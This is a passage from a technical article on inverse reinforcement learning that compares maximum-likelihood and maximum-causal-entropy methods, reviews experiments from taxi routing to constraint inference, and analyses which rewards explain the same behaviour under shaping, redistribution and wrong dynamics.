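*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) proves the equivalence for discounted infinite-horizon problems. It also shows that the optimal values of the two problems differ only in sign, although the printed theorem omits the minus sign. In the example with two routes, the highest average log-likelihood is 0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4 = −0.67, and the causal entropy of the fitted policy is 0.67.

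### When the record doesn't match the dynamics

A real record is finite, and its luck rarely averages exactly zero. Suppose an observer has ten trips, six by the safe route and four by the shortcut. The likelihood of the actions doesn't depend on how the shortcuts turned out, so it always gives x = 0.19. Feature matching uses the recorded share of bad endings. If f shortcuts failed, the model must end badly on f/10 of trips, which requires a shortcut rate of f/5:

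| Failures in four shortcuts | Chance of this record | x from the likelihood of the actions | x from matching recorded features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 0.19 | falls without limit |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.19 | −1.77 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0.19 | 1.81 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.19 | 3.77 |

When three shortcuts fail, feature matching implies that the demonstrator prefers the bad state to the good one. The two methods agree only when exactly two shortcuts fail, which happens with probability 3/8.

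They disagree because the luck in the record depends on the weights:

sample log-likelihood = w · μ̂ − V₀(s₀) − average luck in the record

With three failures, the average luck is 0.1 × (x − 1). Its derivative with respect to x is 0.1, which equals the recorded share of bad endings (0.3) minus the share that four shortcuts produce on average (0.2).

*Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (Zeng, Hong and Garcia, 2022), the journal version of the same work, derives the discounted form of this equation. It drops the luck term and maximises the rest, which it calls the surrogate likelihood. The surrogate is the negative of the dual with recorded features. The paper argues that the surrogate approximates the expected log-likelihood more accurately than the sample log-likelihood does, but this isn't true in general. In the example with two routes,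 the surrogate equals the sample log-likelihood plus luck, and luck only adds noise because it averages zero after either choice.

They also bound the surrogate's error. If rewards lie between 0 and C, then with probability at least 1 − δ the surrogate from n demonstrations is within

C/(1 − γ) × √(log(2/δ)/(2n))

of the expected log-likelihood. With C = 1, γ = 0.9 and 1,000 demonstrations, this is 0.43 at 95% confidence. The bound holds for a reward chosen before seeing the data. Zeng and colleagues apply it to the fitted reward as well, but that reward depends on the data, so it would need a bound that covers all candidate rewards at once.

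The surrogate does have the advantage of always being concave for linear rewards, while the sample log-likelihood may not be. Both V and its average over next states are convex functions of the weights. The sample log-likelihood adds the average of V over possible next states and subtracts V at the next state that occurred. These terms cancel when the recorded transitions match the dynamics, but otherwise some of the convex part can remain and make the log-likelihood curve upwards.

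For example, suppose a passenger can stay ashore, for a reward of 0, or board a ferry. Half the time the ferry turns back, also for a reward of 0. Otherwise it reaches an island, where the passenger can go left for a reward of w or right for a reward of −w. The only demonstration is a trip in which the passenger boarded and the ferry turned back.

| w | Probability of boarding | Sample log-likelihood | Surrogate |
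|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.73 | −0.31 | −1.32 |
| 0 | 0.59 | −0.53 | −0.88 |
| 2 | 0.73 | −0.31 | −1.32 |

The sample log-likelihood isn't concave, because a concave function can't be lower at a midpoint than at both ends. Boarding is more likely for a passenger with a strong preference in either direction, because reaching the island is then worth more. The surrogate instead peaks at w = 0, since the recorded trip collected no reward of either kind. If the record had a second trip on which the ferry reached the island, the chance outcomes of the two trips would balance out and the sample log-likelihood would be concave.

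The problem also arises with real data. Economists fit the same kind of likelihood to records of repeated decisions in dynamic discrete choice models. Zeng and colleagues state, without giving the calculation, that the undiscounted sample likelihood is non-concave for one group of data from John Rust's study of bus engine replacement.

The remedy is to take only the actions from the record and compute their outcomes from the known dynamics. This keeps the surrogate concave without treating chance outcomes as evidence of preference. Ziebart and colleagues state their gradient in this form, with empirical features "given the complete policy". The method needs action frequencies for every reachable state, even those the demonstrator never visited. It also weights each decision by how often the dynamics lead to it, instead of how often it appears in the record, so in longer problems it can still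 give different reward weights from the sample likelihood.

Another approach is to penalise large weights, which Huang and colleagues do by adding (λ/2)|w|² to the dual. For the record with four successful shortcuts, x settles at about −1.23 when λ = 0.1, instead of falling without limit. They prove that if the values and feature expectations are exact, the excess loss from estimating the features falls in proportion to 1/n. If the values are approximate, part of their error bound remains no matter how many demonstrations there are.

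Gleave and Habryka penalised the distance between a task's reward weights and the average weights of related tasks. They tested this on a 9-by-9 grid where moves went sideways one time in five. With 1,000 demonstrations from each of two related tasks, their method learned a near-optimal policy for a third task from two demonstrations in all five runs. Fitting the third task alone took at least 50 demonstrations. The penalty helps only if the tasks have similar rewards.

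### The discounted likelihood

With a discount factor, the log probability of an action becomes r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)|s,a] − V(s). Adding these up no longer makes the values cancel, because each V enters once with a factor of γ and once without. Multiplying the log probability of decision t by γᵗ restores the cancellation:

Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ) = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) − V(s₀) − Σ γᵗ⁺¹ {V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(s′)|sₜ,aₜ]}

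Exponentiating the left side and multiplying by the start and transition probabilities gives Gleave and Toyer's discounted likelihood. For linear rewards, its expected gradient is the difference between the demonstrated and modelled discounted features. This is the gradient of the discounted dual with the opposite sign.

The discounted likelihood is not a normalised probability. At the junction with three equal trajectories, its values added up to 1.24, because raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power below 1 makes it larger. Dividing by the total would normalise it, but the total depends on the reward, so the gradient would no longer be the difference in features.

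An observer can instead use the ordinary likelihood of a discounting agent, which weights every decision equally. Its logarithm contains an extra term, −(1 − γ) times the sum of the values of all states after the first, so maximising it is not the same as matching discounted features. If the demonstrator follows the model, the true reward maximises both the ordinary and the discounted log-likelihood in expectation, because the true action probabilities are the best predictions in every state, however much weight that state gets. With γ = 0.9, the discounted likelihood gives the 21st decision only 12% of the weight of the first, so if the model is wrong, maximising this likelihood favours fitting early decisions over late ones.

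When only the first N decisions of an endless process are recorded, the values cancel except for V(s₀) and an additional term, γᴺV(s_N), where s_N is the last recorded state. The factor γᴺ shrinks as N grows, and *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) accordingly describes discounted maximum likelihood and MCE IRL as equivalent for linear rewards when the trajectories are long enough.

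### Rewards that are not linear

The likelihood needs a reward for every state and action, but the reward does not have to be a weighted sum of features. It can be any function r_θ with adjustable parameters θ, such as a neural network. The soft Bellman recursion and the luck decomposition are unchanged, and the expected gradient becomes

∇ℓ(θ) = E_demo[Σ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ,aₜ)] − E_θ[Σ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ,aₜ)]

The first average is over the demonstrations, and the second is over the model's trajectories. The derivatives of the reward replace the features, so the fitting algorithm hardly changes.

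The original justification no longer applies when the reward is non-linear. Gleave and Toyer point out that the solution is then not the maximum-entropy policy that matches a fixed list of features. The reward's derivatives change with θ, so the quantities to match change during fitting. Gleave and Toyer add that the method still seems to work well in practice.

Concavity is no longer guaranteed either. In the two-route example, suppose an observer writes the value of the bad state as x = θ² − 1. The best fit, x = 0.19, corresponds to both θ = 1.09 and θ = −1.09. The gradient is also zero at θ = 0, because a small change in θ has almost no effect on x there. A gradient method that starts at θ = 0 stays at x = −1 and predicts shortcuts on 27% of trips instead of 40%.

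For non-linear rewards, Zeng and colleagues therefore guarantee only that their algorithm approaches a point where the gradient is zero. The algorithm alternates one step of policy improvement with one reward update, instead of solving the planning problem completely each time. With exact soft values and a suitable step size, the average squared size of the gradient falls in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds, so reducing it tenfold takes about 100 times as many rounds. The proof assumes that the reward changes smoothly with its parameters.

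In tests on five simulated robots, with five expert trajectories for each, the algorithm scored higher than the other methods on four robots and slightly below the best one on the humanoid. These results support using non-linear rewards. However, in the standard versions of these simulators, the state and action determine the next state, so the tests can't show whether the luck term improves the estimates.

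## Does the causal version predict behaviour better?

When transitions are deterministic, as in those robot simulators, MaxEnt IRL and MCE IRL make the same predictions. To test which predicts behaviour better, researchers need random transitions, a demonstrator whose choices depend on those transitions, and both models fitted to the same data. Much of the evidence for either method lacks at least one of these.

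### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues tested MaxEnt IRL on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers, who drove more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They matched the records to a road map, split them into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. They trained the models on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403. Each of the map's more than 300,000 road segments was a state, and 22 features counted the miles driven on each type of road and the turns of each type.

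Each model predicted a trip's route from its start and destination. One baseline picked the fastest route based on each road's speed. Another, maximum margin planning, looks for reward weights that make the demonstrated route better than every alternative by a margin. The comparison also included the best-value model, using both its most likely route and the route with the highest total reward under its fitted weights.

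| Model | Average distance matched | Trips matched for at least 90% of their distance | Average log probability of the real route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Best-value model, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Best-value model, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| MaxEnt IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

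MaxEnt IRL did best on every measure, and the differences were significant at the 1% level. Its lead in distance matched was only about one percentage point. The gap in log probability is more impressive, since it means that MaxEnt IRL typically gave the driver's real route about 2.9 times the probability that the best-value model did. (The paper's text describes this last measure as covering the training trips, but the caption of its table says withheld trips.)

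These results favour weighting whole routes rather than using the best-value model. They have no bearing on causal entropy, because Ziebart and colleagues modelled the road network as deterministic. In their model, every turn leads to one known road segment, although real drivers meet red lights and traffic jams.

### Three tests of the causal method

The 2010 paper compares the two entropy methods directly in one experiment, a simulated pursuit game. Three agents take turns on a four-by-four grid. Each agent has a mobility between 0.2 and 1, the probability that an attempted move succeeds, and a reward between −1 and 1 for sharing a cell with each of the others. Play can become complex because the game continues after a capture. For example, Ziebart and colleagues observed that an evader would sometimes help its pursuer corner a second, more desirable evader.

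The researchers generated demonstrations that were not soft-optimal. They computed optimal policies for a range of planning horizons, then drew a horizon at random and followed its policy. They did this for six random settings of the game, each with five training trajectories and one test trajectory of 40 steps. The comparison model was the latent CRF, which computes its action probabilities with the dynamics-weighted formula.

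The causal model consistently scored a lower perplexity, which is usually defined as the exponential of the average of −log P over the actions taken. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The 2010 paper prints only the average log probability, without the minus sign or the exponential.

This is the right kind of comparison, but it is small. Ziebart and colleagues plotted one model's perplexity against the other's for the three agents in each setting, so the plot doesn't show whether the gap widens as mobility falls. The other agents' moves are also a source of randomness, because each agent has to treat them as chance events. The simulated agents maximise expected reward, which put the risk-seeking latent CRF at a disadvantage from the start. The results show that the causal model better predicts agents who average over chance outcomes, but they don't show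 that people average over them.

The second experiment used a helicopter simulator with linear dynamics and random noise. The researchers generated five hovering trajectories of 100 steps by adding noise to the actions of an optimal controller. They then fitted one cost function with MCE IRL and another with maximum margin planning, computed the optimal controller for each, and scored both controllers on the true cost. Maximum margin planning did badly because no cost function makes such noisy behaviour optimal. The controller from MCE IRL did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better.

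This result follows from the quadratic cost. The soft-optimal policy matches the demonstrator's average squares and products of the state and action variables, so it has the same expected cost. Its actions vary randomly around a mean equal to the optimal controller's action, and removing that variation can only lower a quadratic cost. The experiment didn't include the dynamics-weighted formula, which would generally give a different controller because noise changes how its values depend on the state.

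The remaining experiment simulates a mechanic with a car that won't start. The mechanic can test or replace parts, and each action has a cost to the owner, a profit for the mechanic and a duration. The data were generated by adding random noise to the optimal action values and choosing the action with the highest result. MCE IRL predicted the mechanic's actions better than a Markov model based on how often each action had occurred, even with a tenth of the training data. But the Markov model has no information about how cars fail and doesn't plan ahead, so the advantage may have nothing to do with causal entropy. Only the pursuit game isolates the effect of how a model treats random transitions.

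### Exact and approximate MaxEnt IRL

Snoswell and colleagues also ran experiments with random transitions, but they compared different ways of computing the same model. One test used FrozenLake, a standard 16-state grid where moves have random outcomes. They drew 50 demonstrations from an optimal policy and learned a reward from them. To measure the error, they found the best policy for the learned reward and added up how much worse it was than the truly best policy, over all starting states. The table gives means and 90% confidence intervals from 50 repetitions:

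| Algorithm | Error of the learned reward | Log-likelihood of the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 55.2 ± 18.3 | −133 ± 8 |
| 2008 version | 634.0 ± 0.0 | −336 ± 31 |
| 2010 version | 596.7 ± 3.9 | −365 ± 33 |

The "2010 version" comes from a revised edition of the 2008 paper, not from the 2010 paper that introduced MCE IRL. All three algorithms are therefore versions of MaxEnt IRL, and the table shows the benefit of exact computation.

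Snoswell and colleagues also found that the exact algorithm's error on FrozenLake levelled off above zero as the number of demonstrations grew. The optimal policy reaches the goal in only about 82% of episodes, and when they kept only the successful episodes, the error fell to zero. This fits the interpretation of the dynamics-weighted formula as a description of runs filtered by reward. But the experiment had no causal-entropy baseline, so it can't show whether MCE IRL would have learned the right reward from the unfiltered demonstrations.

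Their largest test used 19,359 taxi trips in Porto, on a network of 292,604 road segments. The exact algorithm predicted routes better than a rule that always takes the shortest path. The 2008 algorithm did far worse than that rule, matching roughly a tenth of the distance. This is surprising given its success in Pittsburgh, but Ziebart and colleagues had compared each route only with a limited set of reasonably good ones, which may explain the difference. In any case, the Porto network was deterministic too.

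### Recognising a task from a failed attempt

*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) gives a more direct comparison. Its method infers which task an agent was attempting. A task is a set of acceptable trajectories, and the reward depends only on whether the agent's trajectory is in that set. In the paper's example, an agent tries to reach a yellow tile while avoiding red ones, but wind pushes it off course and it fails. The observer sees only this one attempt.

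With the probability of a slip set to 1/32 and the demonstrator's expected success rate set to 90%, the causal model made the full task more than three times as likely as either half of it, or as no task at all. The non-causal model ranked the full task last, although it was the correct explanation. Log-likelihoods under this model, relative to no task, were −2.83 for avoiding red, −3.16 for reaching yellow and −3.17 for the full task. The full task was therefore about 24 times less likely than the hypothesis that the agent had no goal.

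The difference arises because only the causal likelihood avoids penalising the agent for bad luck. However, the comparison covers just one trajectory at one noise level.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia also gave the causal model six demonstrations of a more complicated task, including one that failed because the agent kept slipping. Among eight candidate tasks, the correct one had the highest log-likelihood, 12 units above the runner-up. They did not run the non-causal model on this problem.

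### Inferring what is forbidden

Constraint inference assumes that the reward is known and looks for states or actions that the demonstrator must avoid. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry used the MaxEnt formula to find these constraints. Forbidding some trajectories removes their weight from the partition function, which makes the remaining ones more likely. The best constraint is the one that removes the most weight without excluding any demonstration. Their search repeatedly adds the constraint that raises the likelihood most. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on this method and also starts from the formula for deterministic transitions.

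When transitions are random, a demonstrator can enter a forbidden state by accident. Suppose that moves on a grid go astray one time in ten, in one of seven random directions. If each of 100 demonstrations passes next to a forbidden cell once, the chance that at least one enters it is about 76%. If one does, a method that requires every demonstration to respect the constraint would classify the cell as allowed.

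*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) replaces the trajectory formula with the soft-optimal policy and restricts actions instead of outcomes. An action is forbidden if its probability of leading to a dangerous state exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, a demonstrator may not try to enter a dangerous cell, because the attempt would succeed nine times in ten, but may walk past one.

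To compare constraints, they compute F = exp(V₊(s₀) − V(s₀)), where V₊ is the soft value with the extra constraint and V the value without it. A backward recursion gives F at every state:

Fₜ(s) = Σ πₜ(a|s) exp(Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) log Fₜ₊₁(s′))

The outer sum runs over the actions that remain allowed, π is the policy without the extra constraint, and F is 1 after the last decision. Suppose a model assigns probability 1/2 to the walker at the pond taking the ice. Forbidding the ice gives F = 1/2 and doubles the probability of every walk through the woods or the field. If all ten observed walks go through the woods or the field, they are 1,024 times as likely with the constraint as without it.

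McPherson and colleagues divide the likelihood of every demonstration by F and choose the constraint with the smallest F. In general, this division is exact only when transitions are deterministic. When transitions are stochastic, the constraint also changes the luck term in the likelihood, so the rule is correct for the average log-likelihood over many demonstrations but not for each one.

They tested the method on a grid with eight directions of movement and the slip probability of 0.1 used above. The data were 100 simulated demonstrations from the same soft-optimal model that the method assumes. They report that the algorithm had recovered the true constraints by its fifth step, but they note in the caption to their results that the sixth step picked a wrong constraint and missed true ones outside the area that the demonstrations covered. They did not run the earlier MaxEnt method for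 comparison, and a better result in that comparison could have come from the new kind of constraint instead of from causal entropy.

Later work bases the choice between the methods on the type of environment. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists the MaxEnt methods under deterministic dynamics and the causal-entropy methods under stochastic dynamics. This grouping follows from the theory and doesn't measure how much the choice affects accuracy. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* reports a mean squared error of 0.25 for McPherson and colleagues' method, compared with 0.36 for *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* and 0.027 for its own method. But the test grid was deterministic, so random transitions can't explain the ranking.

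### Varying the amount of randomness

None of these experiments varies only the amount of randomness. The example with a safe route and a shortcut suggests what such a test might find. Suppose the safe route and a successful shortcut are equally good, a failed shortcut is 4 units worse, and the demonstrator follows the soft-optimal policy. The latent CRF can use whatever value for the failure best predicts the demonstrator's choices.

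| Chance that the shortcut fails | Demonstrator takes the shortcut | Perplexity, causal model | Perplexity, latent CRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1.44 | 1.63 |
| 0.9 | 3% | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 2% | 1.09 | 1.09 |

The causal model is correct here by assumption, so the table only shows how much the choice of model can matter. The models agree when the shortcut always succeeds or always fails, and they differ most at the intermediate probabilities.

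The gap also depends on how much worse failure is than success. If the shortcut fails half the time and the difference is less than about 1.39 units, the latent CRF can match the demonstrator's choices exactly, although it overestimates the loss from failure. If the difference is 100 units, the models' predictions differ even when the shortcut fails only one time in 32. The demonstrator then takes the shortcut on about 4% of trips, while the latent CRF predicts at least 49%.

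## Which rewards explain the same behaviour equally well?

Different rewards can lead to exactly the same choices, so a model that predicts behaviour perfectly may still have the wrong reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes every reward that fits a demonstrator's policy. The description applies when the observer knows the exact policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor γ, and the demonstrator follows the soft-optimal policy for some reward r(s,a) over an infinite horizon with γ below 1.

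### One free number for each state

The logarithm of the soft-optimal policy is log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Replacing Q with its definition from the soft Bellman recursion and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)|s,a]

Every reward that explains the policy has this form, where V is that reward's soft value function. The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except V.

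It turns out that V can be anything. Choose any function v of the state and define

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)|s,a]

To check that this reward produces the policy, try V = v in the recursion. Then Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s), and

log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)) = v(s) + log Σₐ π(a|s) = v(s)

because the action probabilities add up to 1. So v satisfies the soft Bellman equations. With γ below 1 these equations have only one solution, which means that v is the soft value function of the new reward and exp(Q − V) is the original policy.

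Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk numbers, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent ones because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one per state. One of them is harmless, since setting v to a constant c in every state only adds (1 − γ)c to every reward.

Cao and colleagues illustrated the problem with a randomly generated environment of 10 states and 5 actions. The reward has 50 values, one for each state-action pair, but the policy provides only 40 independent constraints on them. They gave a fitting program the exact policy and transition probabilities and ran it from six random starting points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy with errors on the order of 0.0001 but did not match the true reward.

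The same ambiguity exists with a finite horizon if the reward can change from one decision to the next. The function v then also depends on the time step, and only its value after the last decision is fixed. Cao and colleagues also weight the entropy term by λ, which multiplies log π in the formula. An observer who doesn't know λ therefore doesn't know the scale of the log π term either.

### Every policy has an explanation

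Setting v to zero gives r(s,a) = log π(a|s). This reward explains any policy that gives every action a positive probability, even if the demonstrator is a driver who turns at random or a walker who seeks out the thinnest ice. If the observer places no restriction on the reward, finding one that fits is therefore no evidence that the demonstrator was pursuing a goal.

With this reward, the soft value is zero in every state, so the agent has no reason to plan ahead. A commuter driving across town to an office would make each turn only because that turn is rewarding in itself. Cao and colleagues call such an agent myopic.

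The reward log π also makes the dynamics-weighted formula correct for random transitions. The exponential of a trajectory's total reward is then the product of its action probabilities, so the formula gives the trajectory's true probability, and Z equals 1. In the example where 40% of trips took the shortcut, a reward of log 0.6 for the safe route and log 0.4 for the shortcut fits the demonstrations exactly, including the 50% failure rate. But this reward doesn't show how bad it is for the shortcut to fail. Cao and colleagues therefore warn that such a reward may not carry over to agents who face other transition probabilities.

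In deterministic, undiscounted problems, the values cancel along each trajectory whether or not they are constant, so the suggestion that MaxEnt IRL assumes a myopic demonstrator from the outset is too strong for these problems.

Maximising causal entropy selects a unique policy among those that match the feature expectations, but it doesn't select a unique reward. All the rewards in Cao and colleagues' formula produce that policy, and therefore the same causal entropy. So although Gleave and Toyer describe the maximum entropy principle as a way to break ties between reward functions that lead to the same feature expectations, it gives no reason to prefer any of these rewards over the others.

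### An exactly optimal demonstrator leaves more open

An optimal demonstrator reveals less than a soft-optimal one, because mistakes carry information. For comparison, write the reward as

r(s,a) = v(s) − γ E[v(s′)|s,a] − c(s,a)

where c(s,a) is a shortfall. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, c(s,a) must equal −log π(a|s), which the observer knows. For an optimal demonstrator, v is the ordinary value function, and c(s,a) is zero for the actions taken and any number from zero upwards for the others. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, express the second case as a set of linear constraints on r and v.

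Suppose a demonstrator with two actions picks the first one 90% of the time. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal, the first action is better by exactly log 9, or about 2.20. If an optimal demonstrator instead picks the first action every time, that action could be better by any positive amount, such as 0.001 or 1,000.

When an optimal demonstrator takes only one action in each state, there are n free values and n(k − 1) free shortfalls, one for each action not taken. Together they make nk unknowns, the same number as in the reward. The observed policy limits these unknowns but doesn't determine any of them.

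The constant reward always satisfies these limits, with every shortfall equal to zero. Kim and colleagues point out that a solver may return this uninformative reward, depending on its objective or how it breaks ties. Amin and Singh describe much earlier IRL work as designing rules to select one reward from those that fit. If the demonstrator is instead soft-optimal and every state has the same number of actions, the constant reward can explain only a uniform policy.

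### Shaping, with and without chance

The free term v(s) − γ E[v(s′)|s,a] is closely related to potential shaping, which adds γh(s′) − h(s) to a reward. When transitions are deterministic, only one next state is possible, so the average disappears and the free term is ordinary potential shaping with h = −v. Over an infinite run, the added rewards cancel:

Σ γᵗ [γh(sₜ₊₁) − h(sₜ)] = −h(s₀)

An agent that gains a shaping reward by entering a state loses it on leaving. Shaping therefore changes the value of every run from the same start by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policies of every MDP unchanged. The soft-optimal policy doesn't change either, because shaping lowers both Q(s,a) and V(s) by h(s).

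With random transitions, a reward of the form r(s,a) cannot depend on which state happens to follow. It can include only the average of v over the possible next states. The free term is then shaping averaged over outcomes, and its total along a run is

v(s₀) + Σ γᵗ⁺¹ {v(sₜ₊₁) − E[v(s′)|sₜ,aₜ]}

The terms in braces measure luck, as in the likelihood, and average zero under any policy. The returns of individual runs can change by different amounts, but the expected return of every policy from s₀ changes by the same amount, v(s₀). This holds only if the average uses the true transition probabilities, so changing those probabilities changes which rewards are equivalent.

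A small example has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and switch. Staying always works. The demonstrator chooses each action half the time in both states, and γ is 0.9. Take v(A) = 10 and v(B) = 0. If switching always works, the reward for switching in A is

log 0.5 + 10 − 0.9 × 0 = 9.31

If switching works 80% of the time, the agent remains in A one time in five, and the reward is

log 0.5 + 10 − 0.9 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0) = 7.51

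The four rewards are:

| State | Action | Switching always works | Switching works 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stay | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| A | Switch | 9.31 | 7.51 |
| B | Stay | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| B | Switch | −9.69 | −7.89 |

Each column produces the uniform policy under its own dynamics. Leaving A earns a large reward, which exactly offsets the loss of moving to B, a state worth 10 less. When switching sometimes fails, the expected loss is smaller, so the reward is too. A constant reward also produces the uniform policy, so the observer can't distinguish an agent that is indifferent to everything from one that receives 9.31 for one action and −9.69 for another.

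This ambiguity doesn't affect planning in the same environment. Averaged shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so all the rewards that fit the behaviour rank the policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list all the changes that preserve this order: potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and redistribution of reward among outcomes. If the demonstrator is exactly optimal, however, rewards that fit can rank the non-optimal policies differently, except in an environment with one state and two actions.

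### Moving reward between outcomes

Redistribution becomes possible when the reward can also depend on the next state, as in r(s,a,s′). An agent chooses actions by comparing expected values, so only the reward's average over next states affects its choice. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define redistribution as any change to r(s,a,s′) that keeps this average the same for every state and action. They prove that a soft-optimal policy determines such a reward only up to potential shaping and redistribution.

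Suppose, for example, that the walker in March considers a soaking as bad as 30 extra minutes, on top of the time spent wading. The ice breaks one time in five, so the average penalty for stepping onto it is 6 minutes. A second walker doesn't mind getting wet but dislikes being on the ice, and counts every crossing as 6 extra minutes whether or not the ice breaks. The two walkers behave identically at this pond. On thinner ice that breaks half the time, the first walker's average penalty rises to 15 minutes, while the second's stays at 6.

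If a transition never happens, its reward doesn't affect the average and can take any value. For example, in midwinter, when the ice always holds, walkers' choices contain no information about how much they mind getting soaked.

Rewards of the form r(s,a) leave nothing to redistribute, because each action in a given state has only one reward. Cao and colleagues note that this simpler form is sufficient in a fixed environment, since r(s,a,s′) can be replaced by its average over next states. The replacement can fail if the transition probabilities change, as the example of the two walkers on thinner ice shows.

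### Inferring a reward with the wrong dynamics

Now suppose switching works 80% of the time, but the observer believes it always works. The observer sees the uniform policy, chooses v = (10, 0), and infers the first column of rewards in the table. These rewards fit the policy perfectly under the assumed dynamics but produce a different policy under the true dynamics.

Let D be the new difference V(A) − V(B), and let x be the log odds of switching in A. The difference between the rewards for switching and staying in A is 9, and switching moves the agent to B with probability 0.8, so

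x = 9 − 0.9 × 0.8 × D = 9 − 0.72D

The log odds of switching in B are −x. Subtracting the soft Bellman equation for B from the one for A gives 0.1D = 1 + x. Together these equations give D = 12.20 and x = 0.22, so the agent switches with probability 0.555 in A and 0.445 in B, instead of 0.5 in both.

The inferred reward for trying to leave A is too high by 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8 per attempt, because it compensates the agent for losing A every time, although one attempt in five fails and the agent loses nothing. In B, the reward for trying to reach A is 1.8 too low, because it includes the full deduction for reaching A even when the agent doesn't arrive.

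The size of the error depends on the choice of v, about which the policy contains no information:

| v(A) − v(B) | Switches in A | Switches in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.555 | 0.445 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Only the first row matches the demonstrator. In this example, the rewards that produce the uniform policy under both kinds of dynamics are exactly the constant ones. (This disagreement between environments is useful when an observer has data from both of them.)

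The error is worse if someone uses the inferred reward to compute an optimal policy. Under the true dynamics, every reward that explains the demonstrator makes all policies equally good. With the wrongly inferred reward, the only optimal policy is to leave A and remain in B if v = (10, 0), or to leave B and remain in A if v = (0, 10). Both preferences come from the observer's mistake about how often switching works.

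We can't detect this mistake from the demonstrator's choices, because the assumed dynamics explain them perfectly. We would need a record of states, which would show that a fifth of the attempts to switch fail.

Defining the inferred reward on complete transitions, as log π(a|s) + v(s) − γv(s′), could avoid the error. The agent would then receive the large reward only when it reached B. This reward function gives the uniform policy whatever the transition probabilities are. But an observer who thinks failure is impossible has no evidence for the value the function assigns to a failed switch, because any other value would explain the behaviour equally well under the assumed dynamics.

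Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities in two environments differ, redistribution can make the expected reward in the second environment any number without affecting behaviour in the first. For example, switching in A has an expected reward of 7.51 when it works 80% of the time. A reward of about 158 for success and −593 for failure has the same average, but if the true success rate is 79%, the average falls to zero.

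These rewards are extreme, and the closer the two success rates are, the more extreme they must be. If every reward is between -10 and 10, an error of one percentage point in the success rate changes the average by at most 0.2. An observer who has good reason to limit the size of the rewards can therefore limit the error in the average too. The theorem doesn't assume such a limit, because it concerns what the data alone guarantee.

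Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the corresponding result for an observer who assumes the wrong transition probabilities. If rewards may depend on the next state, no amount of data then guarantees that the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. They compare rewards using a distance between 0 and 1 that is small only when optimising one reward does little harm as measured by the other. Two rewards that are indistinguishable in one environment can be at distance 1 in another, however similar the two environments' transition probabilities are. The distance ignores a reward's overall scale, so limiting the size of rewards doesn't prevent this.

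They prove similar results for a wrong discount factor. In the two-state example with reliable switching and the rewards in the first column, an agent with γ = 0.95 instead of 0.9 would switch with probability 0.38 in A and 0.62 in B. This agent puts more weight on the future, so the reward for leaving A is no longer large enough.

### Narrowing the set and choosing from it

In practice, an observer usually describes the reward with a few features. Two weight vectors w and u then produce the same policy exactly when the difference between their rewards is averaged shaping:

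(w − u) · φ(s,a) = v(s) − γ E[v(s′)|s,a] for some v

If the features can express no averaged shaping other than zero, only one weight vector fits the behaviour. With a separate feature for every state-action pair, all n free numbers remain.

Suppose that the observer in the two-state example, who now knows the true dynamics, uses one feature for being in A and another for attempting to switch. The equation then forces the two weight vectors to be equal. For the uniform policy, both weights must be zero, which implies that the demonstrator cares about neither feature. This conclusion depends on the features being right. If the true rewards are those in the second column of the table, attempts to switch are rewarded in A and penalised in B, which a single weight can't represent. The model still fits the behaviour perfectly, so the fit doesn't show that the features are wrong.

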